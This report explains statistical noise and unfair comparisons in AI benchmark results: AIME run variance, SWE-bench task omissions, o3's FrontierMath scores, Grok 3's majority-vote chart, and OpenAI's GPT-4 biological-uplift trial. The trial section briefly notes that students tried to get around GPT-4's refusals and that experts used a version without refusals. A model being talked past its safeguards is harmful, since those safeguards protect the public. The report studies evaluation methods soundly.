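Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the DeepSeek starting model 64 times on the 2024 questions and published the score of each run. The average was 31.2%, but scores in 62 consecutive runs ranged from 20.0% (six correct) to 43.3% (13 correct), with a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, or 1.8 questions.

If we pick two of the 62 runs at random, they differ by two or more questions 58% of the time. So if two developers each tested this model once, their published scores would more often than not be at least 6.7 percentage points apart. A two-question lead in single runs of two different models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

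The spread narrows as scores approach 100%, because there are fewer questions that a model might either solve or miss. If its answers are independent, a model that averages 95% can have a standard deviation between runs of up to 4.0 points, which is still more than the 3.3 points that one question is worth.

### What 64 runs leave uncertain

DeepSeek averages 64 runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 79.8% on AIME 2024 for the company's R1 model and 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, a lead of less than a fifth of a question. Averaging 64 runs divides the noise between runs by eight, the square root of 64, which reduces it from 6.0 points to 0.75 for the small model above. When Zhu and colleagues repeated all 64 runs, the small model averaged 31.2% again, while a larger one moved from 54.4% to 55.8%.

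The number of runs a test needs depends on how much its scores vary. For a standard deviation of s and an acceptable error of ε, the number of runs is

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With s at 6.0 points and ε at 1 point, N is 97. Zhu and colleagues estimated 93 for this model, and between 69 and 116 across four models and two years of AIME. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 14 to 28 runs were enough.

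Averaging more runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions, the other term in Miller's framework. A single run at 31.2% has a total standard error of √(0.312 × 0.688 / 30), or 8.5 points. Subtracting the variance between runs (8.5² − 6.0²) leaves a standard error of about 6 points from the questions. The same model averaged 23.7% over 64 runs on the 2025 questions, 7.5 points lower than on the 2024 ones. Scores on two random sets of 30 questions would often differ by that much, so the gap doesn't show that the 2025 questions were harder or that the model had seen the 2024 questions in training.

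Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems five times each, with two different prompts. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed 80% of the time, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the small model on AIME, the limit is about 30%, probably in part because it ran with a setting that makes answers more random.

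They also tested the common shortcut of treating all 495 answers from a model as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating how well a model would do on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating how well it did on these 99 problems. With intervals that accounted for the repeated problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be told apart.

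Repeating runs helps more when a developer also compares two models question by question, as Miller recommends. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. When a developer runs each model once and compares only overall scores, a model that solves about half the questions needs a lead of roughly 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging many runs and comparing question by question reduces the required lead to 2 to 4 points.

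### Which training gains survived

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested Open-RS3 and many other models that researchers had trained to reason better. They first measured how much the same model's score varies between runs. They ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, a 40-question contest called AMC 2023 and a 500-question mathematics test, using a new seed (a number that sets a run's random choices) every time. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot exceed 9.1 points.

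Other conditions also changed the scores. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Among three prompt formats, models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in their usual chat format and worse with no format. Average scores on AIME 2024 differed across five computer clusters by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for a larger DeepSeek model. Luck may explain part of those gaps, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even if the cluster made no difference.

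Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran the models under the same conditions, ten times each on AIME. Dang and Ngo reported the published scores below, both for their own models and for earlier ones. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | Published, AIME 2024 | Re-test, AIME 2024 | Re-test, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek starting model | 28.8% | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
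| Open-RS1 | 30.0% | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0% | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 32.5% | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

Open-RS3's published gain of 18 points over the starting model shrank to 1 point on re-testing. A lucky run probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the published score of 46.7% is 3.7 standard deviations above the re-test average. The test conditions probably differed as well.

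The other benchmarks support that explanation. Dang and Ngo reported that training raised the score on AMC 2023 from 63% to 80%. In the re-test, the starting model scored 71.5% and Open-RS2, the model behind the 80%, scored 73.0%. The gain shrank from 17 points to 1.5, and about half of that drop came from the starting model scoring higher than its published figure. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 scored slightly above their published 52.4%, but they had almost no lead because the starting model scored 52.4% instead of its published 43.3%. Dang and Ngo had taken the starting model's scores from other publications instead of testing it under their own conditions.

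They had also tracked AMC scores during training and published the models from step 50 or 100, before performance declined. Using the same test to choose the stopping point and to produce the published score is a form of best-of-N selection.

Some gains held up. DeepScaleR beat the starting model by 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 questions, although its published lead for 2024 had been 14 points. Supervised training on worked solutions from larger models also produced gains that carried over to the 2025 questions. Light-R1, which its developers trained from a larger DeepSeek model, gained only 0.7 points on the 2024 questions.

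Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but its 6-point gain on the 2024 questions is larger than noise between runs would easily produce, since the difference between the two ten-run averages has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gain fell to 1.7 points on the 2025 questions, so it may be specific to the 2024 set.

### Agents and the machines they run on

Repeating AIME takes little computation compared with repeating a test of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts that used about 426,000 tokens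 (word fragments) each.

The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one example at that setting, two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and patched the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

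Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the median spread they observed, detecting a true 2-point improvement four times out of five takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks.

Smaller agent tests vary more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same setup on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that involve calling outside tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the task outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points, so something may have affected many tasks in the same run. One possible cause is the AI judge, which writes new grading criteria each time. Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on an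 office-software task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that began from an identical state.

The computers that run the test can also change the score. Anthropic's 2026 study *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* used Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier edition of the command-line benchmark. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Its system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient.

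Anthropic then ran one Claude model with six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points, more than chance would readily explain. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in the success rate was within the noise. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The test had become easier because the model could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

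On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, having five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic reported no error estimate for this gain. If all the attempts were independent, its standard error could be as large as 1.5 points, so this smaller effect is less certain.

Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the developers had documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used the same method to set resource limits for version 4.0. They also gave every task eight hours, and reported fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

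### Training the same model again

Training a model again with a new seed produces a different model, which may be better or worse. Running one finished model several times does not measure this variation.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, checked how often publishers report this variation. They examined the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in October 2026, and 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. Fine-tuned models are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. Two models in each group had no model card, the document that describes a model, which left 98 and 198 cards.

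Only three of the 198 cards in the random group (1.5%) gave results from more than one training run, and none of the 98 did. The 95% Wilson interval for the random group is 0.5% to 4.4%, so reporting multiple runs is rare among these models even after allowing for chance. Many of the publishers are much smaller than the companies that publish frontier system cards, so the figure may not apply to those companies.

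Two cards, one from each group, disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds. Four other disclosures were about choosing among different training settings. The remaining publishers may have trained only once, or chosen the best of several runs without saying so.

An average over several training runs can also mislead. Choi and colleagues trained detectors of false statements in AI answers, using 36 combinations of model and data and 59 training runs for each. With one combination, most of the detectors scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one in five fell below the required level and several were close to guessing. The average fell between the two groups, where almost no detector scored. Someone who trains such a detector once needs to know how often training fails. Even if none of the 59 runs had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be just below 5%.

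### Signs in a printed score

AIME scores such as 30.0%, 43.3% and 46.7% correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 30, which suggests a single run. One such score is weak evidence, because about 3% of averages over many runs would also round to a whole number of questions, but several together are much stronger evidence. All three Open-RS models have AIME scores that are multiples of 1/30 and AMC scores that are multiples of 1/40. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 runs for these models, but three AIME averages over 32 runs would all match multiples of 1/30 only about once in 30,000 times. The printed scores therefore probably come from single runs.

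DeepSeek's 79.8% would require 23.94 correct answers out of 30, so it cannot come from a single run. A score that doesn't match a whole number of correct answers is usually a good sign, because it suggests that the developer averaged several runs, though it doesn't show how many. The Open-RS scores match whole numbers, unlike the starting model's 28.8%, so the comparison probably set single runs against an average.

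Developers use the label "pass@1", meaning the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, for both single-run scores and averages over several runs, so they still need to state the number of runs. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, is more open, giving the average and standard deviation of three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point, and the most variable tests tended to be small, including one with 100 questions.

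A plus-or-minus sign needs an explanation too. DeepScaleR's re-test score of 37.0% could correctly carry any of these four figures:

| Printed as | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ± 2.1 | standard error of the ten-run average on these 30 questions |
| ± 4.1 | 95% interval for that average |
| ± 6.6 | standard deviation between single runs |
| ± 12 | 95% interval for the model's skill on similar questions |

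Hochlehnert and colleagues labelled their ± figures as standard deviations. Without that label, a reader might mistake ± 6.6 for the uncertainty of the average and dismiss a real gain, or mistake ± 2.1 for the full uncertainty and trust a lead that new questions could reverse. Wang criticised the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its confidence intervals covered only the noise between runs. Anthropic's standard errors for version 4.0 may also cover only this noise.

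### When one run is enough

A single run can be enough when the difference is large. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that one run of each agent would usually detect a 10-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified.

One run per question can also be the best use of a limited budget, if the developer spends the savings on more questions. Zhou and colleagues give the ideal number of runs as

R = √(w × c / (b × g))

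where w is the randomness within questions, b is the variation between them, c is the cost of a new question and g is the cost of one more answer. On their programming problems, repetition became worthwhile once a new question cost more than about 3.5 answers. This favours repeated runs on AIME, because nobody can add questions to a past contest.

When repeating every test is too expensive, a developer can repeat the test on one system and publish the spread in its scores. *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early software repair agent, reported mostly single runs because of the cost, but included six runs of its main setup. The scores ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. If the other setups varied about as much, readers could use this spread to judge which differences between setups were too small to trust.

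Wang adds that a sample of one can be enough for a problem so hard that solving it once is informative, such as an important open question in mathematics. But once models can solve some of the problems in a set, comparing their scores again requires the usual number of questions and runs.

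## Launch charts for GPT-5, o3 and Grok 3: dropped tasks, extra attempts and unequal comparators

Companies usually launch a model with a chart that compares its scores with those of older models and rivals. The comparison can be unfair even when every score is accurate, because the models may have been tested on different tasks or given different numbers of attempts or amounts of computing power. The launch charts for o3, Grok 3 and GPT-5, presented between December 2024 and August 2025, had problems of this kind. Each company disclosed at least part of the difference in a caption, a spoken remark or the accompanying text.

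### The 23 missing coding tasks

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but disclosed in a caption in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that it had used only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500, so GPT-5's apparent narrow lead came from comparing scores on different sets of tasks. Anthropic had cautioned in a note in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) that OpenAI's scores came from the smaller set.

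OpenAI had already left out the same 23 tasks in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 with a score of 54.6%. That time it also gave a more cautious figure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the score falls to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. The developer post for GPT-5 has no such figure, but readers can do the same sum:

0.749 × 477 / 500 = 0.715

Counted this way, GPT-5 scores about 71.5%, which is 3 points below Opus 4.1 instead of 0.4 points above it.

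OpenAI said it omitted these tasks because their solutions could not run, or did not reliably pass, on its infrastructure. SWE-bench grades a model's code by running a set of tests. If even the correct solution fails those tests on a company's computers, a model's failure there can't be used to judge its ability.

Both posts list the same 23 tasks, which supports this explanation and makes it unlikely that OpenAI picked them to suit GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* calls the other 477 tasks a "fixed subset", and OpenAI also used them for its older models. This makes GPT-5's lead over o3, which scored 69.1%, a fairer comparison than its lead over Opus 4.1. The conditions still differed slightly, because GPT-5 received a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI said the same prompt did not help o3.

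Other testers have left out tasks too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 489 tasks for Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 484 for Epoch AI's own tests. Anthropic later fixed the technical problems behind its omissions and went back to using all 500 tasks.

### Why zero is a worst case

Counting the omitted tasks as failures assumes that GPT-5 would have solved none of them, although it solved three quarters of the rest. If it had solved all 23, its score on the full set would have been 76.1%. It would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 to match Opus 4.1, and at the rate it solved the other tasks, it would have solved 17.

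Epoch AI's figures suggest that such omissions usually matter little. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 that Epoch AI leaves out. Dropping 16 tasks could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but only for a model that solved every other task and none of those. The two scores imply that GPT-5 mini solved about 10 of the 16, close to its rate on the rest. Epoch AI's 16 tasks may not be among OpenAI's 23, but both organisations left tasks out for technical reasons. If all 500 tasks had worked, GPT-5 would therefore probably have scored much closer to 74.9% than to 71.5%.

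Scoring missing items as zero can be a better assumption when they are missing because the model failed to answer them. In April 2025 the nonprofit ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 visual puzzles from its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, o3 returned answers to only 37, with 82% accuracy, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Its score on all 100 could have been from about 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63.

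ARC Prize found that the earliest answers were more often right, and that the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models failed at lower settings. The 82% was therefore probably much too high, and ARC Prize left it off its leaderboard. o3 answered 93 puzzles at the medium setting. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53%.

Whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 comes first depends on how the missing tasks are treated, but the lead is too small to mean much either way. The 0.4-point gap equals two tasks out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is included. Both companies probably averaged several runs, since neither 74.9% of 477 nor 74.5% of 500 is a whole number of tasks, but averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's figures also had a small advantage, because the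 company published the higher of its scores with and without extended thinking.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct code because it didn't use a function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features the description didn't ask for.

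OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, more than three times as many as OpenAI had left out of its scores. They affect all models, though not necessarily equally, because a model trained on the original fix may produce the right function name.

OpenAI found evidence of such exposure in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

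Others still use the benchmark. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" but continues to publish scores and upgraded its testing software in early 2026. Bjarnason and colleagues used it that year to study randomness between runs, where memorised solutions matter less because each model is compared only with itself. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

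### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with professional mathematicians. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could solve over 25% in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings" (full remark in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and measured about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, called the discrepancy a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

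Chance is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap between the two scores. The first test had 180 problems and the second had 290, so the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better software around the model, or different problems. The model itself had also changed.

Different problems cannot explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 25% for o3 and Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. On those sets, 25% is 45 right answers and 10% is 29. If the later set includes the earlier problems, a model that did equally well on those would have scored at least 15.5% on the later set, even if it failed every new problem. Epoch AI had removed ten problems from the later set to publish them. Even if o3 had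 solved all ten, its other 35 right answers would still have given it 12%.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December, and that the released version did not offer the preview's level of computing power. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76%, or 88% with more computing power, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. The scores came from the same kind of private test set, but OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly. Part of the drop may therefore come from the training data. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

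More computing power is nevertheless the most likely main cause of the gap on FrontierMath, because OpenAI had announced two scores for o3 in December. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out on LessWrong that the lower was at most 10% and the higher at least 25%. The lower score is close to what Epoch AI measured in April, so the preview model could have been about as good as the released one under ordinary conditions, with most of the gap coming from whatever OpenAI did to obtain the higher score. That could have been extra computing power, tools, surrounding software, a majority vote among many answers, or a combination. Glazer did not know which, but he was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the same performance.

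OpenAI later published a third figure for o3, in its table for the GPT-5 launch. The table lists o3 at 15.8% and GPT-5 at 26.3%, a gain of 10.5 points, with both models using only a Python tool. Comparing GPT-5's score with the December headline figure for o3 would instead suggest that OpenAI's models had hardly improved at mathematics in eight months.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. In January, Fortune (2025) called the arrangement "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians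 who wrote problems had not known about the sponsor, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI's access to the solutions makes an outside test of o3 more valuable, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The contract limited who could run such a test. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

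Both of o3's scores also came from a version of the test with many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores rose for all models, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors therefore probably lowered both of o3's scores and are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

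### One attempt, best of k and majority vote

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3 and reported a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, or 28 of the 30 questions. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels the score "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"), which means that the model answered each question 64 times and xAI graded only the most common answer. The launch chart showed this score beside rivals' single-attempt scores.

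This invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. A model attempts four questions five times each, and W, X, Y and Z stand for different wrong answers.

| Question | Five answers | Right on one attempt | Best of five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, W, right, right | 80% | right | right |
| 2 | X, right, Y, right, Z | 40% | right | right |
| 3 | W, W, right, W, X | 20% | right | wrong |
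| 4 | Y, W, Y, X, Y | 0% | wrong | wrong |
| Score | | 35% | 75% | 50% |

The same 20 answers produce three different scores. The single-attempt score is the average share of right answers. Best of five, which developers usually write as pass@5, counts a question as solved if any of its five answers is right. The majority vote counts it as solved if the right answer is the most common one, which doesn't require more than half the votes. On question 2 the model was usually wrong, but it gave a different wrong answer each time, so the right answer was still the most common.

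Best of k can only increase with more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 67% for five attempts and almost 100% for 64. A majority vote instead makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the one scored. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%, a vote among 64 attempts is right about 95% of the time. If the two percentages are reversed, it is right about 5% of the time. Voting therefore helps on a test where the model's most common answer is usually right, and can lower the score on a test where it is often wrong.

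Anyone willing to pay for 64 attempts can take a majority vote without knowing the right answer. Choosing the best of 64 answers requires a way to recognise it, such as a program that checks a proof. Best of k may therefore be the more relevant score for an attacker who needs only one success, or for a researcher who can verify solutions easily, but it is far too optimistic for a student with a homework question.

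On FrontierMath, the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run by October 2025 was 29%, but 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model (Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025)). Epoch AI advised anyone wanting to use a model on such problems to look at the 29%, and treated the 57% as a hint of what future models might do reliably.

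xAI had also published Grok 3's scores for a single attempt. They were 77.3% for the full model and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, had scored 86.6% with one attempt per question in MathArena's tests. Grok 3 was therefore 6.7 points ahead when it had 64 attempts and its rival had one, but 9.3 points behind when both had one.

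An OpenAI employee complained publicly about the comparison. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared only OpenAI's own models (TechCrunch, reprinted on the Kowatek blog). His reply has some merit, because OpenAI had announced o3's higher FrontierMath score without explaining how it differed from the lower one. But it doesn't justify the ranking in xAI's chart. To support that ranking, xAI would have needed to give o3-mini 64 attempts as well. The vote raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, and although o3-mini could have gained at most 13.4, a much smaller gain than Grok 3's could have put it ahead.

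### Comparing two models item by item

Even when two models are tested under the same conditions, the difference between their scores could be due to chance. If both models attempted the same questions, the most precise way to check is the paired comparison Miller recommends, which compares their scores question by question.

Suppose model A solves 375 of 500 tasks and model B solves 360, a lead of 3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference, so the lead could easily be luck. But tasks that both models solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, the difference is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of tasks, and for models of similar ability its standard error is approximately

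√(b + c) / n

If A solves 30 tasks that B misses and B solves 15 that A misses, the standard error is 1.3 points and A's lead is probably real. If those counts are 70 and 55, the standard error is 2.2 points and the same lead is only weak evidence that A is better. Each model's total is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a launch chart which case applies.

Pairing would also have dealt with the 23 missing tasks. Anthropic had results for Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, so it could have calculated the model's score on OpenAI's 477. That score was between 73.3% and 78.1%, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks Opus 4.1 had solved, and GPT-5's 74.9% falls within that range. Neither company's launch post gives results for each task, but such data exist for many other systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides results for 134 AI systems on each of the 500 tasks.

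Occasionally the printed scores are enough to calculate how surprising a lead would be if the two models were equally good. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Forlini found that Astra's score stayed the same after publication, but the score beside it for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The tier has 43 problems, two of which are public, and all these percentages match whole numbers of right answers out of 41. Astra therefore missed just one problem. Fable 5.1 either solved that problem or missed it too, so the calculation for each of Astra's three leads has only two cases.

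| Fable 5.1's printed score | Right out of 41 | Astra's lead | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8% | 36 | 4 problems | 13% to 22% |
| 78% | 32 | 8 problems | 1% to 2% |
| 83% | 34 | 6 problems | 3% to 7% |

The first version of the chart gave only weak evidence that Astra was better at these problems, while the second gave strong evidence even though Astra's own result had not changed. The calculation treats each score as the result of a single run. OpenAI says it publishes the maximum score at any effort level, which gives Astra a further advantage.

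Some of the changes Forlini found did not favour OpenAI. On a health benchmark, the scores of two Anthropic models rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points. On OpenAI's internal version of a hacking test, the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI said it was considering restoring the 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards, so an updated leaderboard may explain some of the other changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute revisions were normal but that developers should report what had changed about the test.

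### Physicians with and without reference materials

The choice of comparator matters just as much when an AI system is compared with people. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published a preprint about MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed about 80% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for generalist physicians. But the physicians were not allowed to consult textbooks, colleagues or online sources, as they normally would for a puzzling case.

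Microsoft's later study, published in Science in October 2026, gave the physicians reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the system was right on 83% of the very hard cases and the physicians on 36%. The system's lead had fallen from 60 points to 47, and it was right 2.3 times as often as the physicians instead of four times. Its own score had risen by 3 points, so the lead shrank because the physicians scored higher.

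Reference materials may not account for all of the physicians' 16-point improvement, since the two studies could also have differed in their participants and cases. Researchers could isolate the materials' effect by randomly assigning physicians to work with or without them and comparing results on the same cases. The results also depend on the type of case. On more typical emergency cases, the system led the physicians by 33 points, scoring 80% to their 47%.

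The system was well ahead in all three comparisons, so a fairer comparator changed only the size of its lead. The most relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. The preprint shows how physicians perform from memory, and the later study is closer to ordinary practice. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would also need to know how well physicians do when they use it.

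## OpenAI's 100-person trial of GPT-4 and biological risk

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4, then its best model, made it easier to find the information needed to create a biological threat. Such trials compare the results of people who have an AI model with those of people who don't, and the difference is called uplift. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the result as "at most a mild uplift" and reports that no difference was statistically significant, so chance remained a plausible explanation. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but developers still run small trials like this one and cite them when deciding how dangerous a newer model is.

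OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone did the same five research tasks. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

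With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, and the other three outcomes showed no clear change. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, whereas the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. The students' smaller gains therefore don't show that they would benefit less from the same model. Some people with access to GPT-4 never used it, which would also have reduced the average gain.

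### What 25 people per group can detect

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n people, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 from the 80%. For 25 people per group, d is 0.8. An effect that large would mean that the average person with the model outscored 79% of the people without it. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement, and these lower the detectable effect to about 0.7.

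A trial could find no significant effect even if the model helped substantially. If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, a single one-sided test with groups of this size would miss the effect 46% of the time. To show that the help is small, a developer needs a confidence interval whose upper end is below the smallest gain that would cause concern.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

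The trial measured five outcomes on five tasks for two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If the model makes no difference, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive when tested at the 5% level. If the 50 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each comparison would have to be significant at the 0.1% level.

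OpenAI applied this correction, but did not say how many comparisons it counted. If it counted 50, the correction greatly reduced the chance of detecting a real effect in any one of them:

| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of detection, one test | Chance after correction for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 34% |
| 1.2 | 99% | 83% |

The correction makes it harder to show an effect. When a developer claims that its product helps people, this guards against false positives that would favour the developer. In a safety test, the developer benefits from finding no effect, so the correction makes the favourable result easier to obtain.

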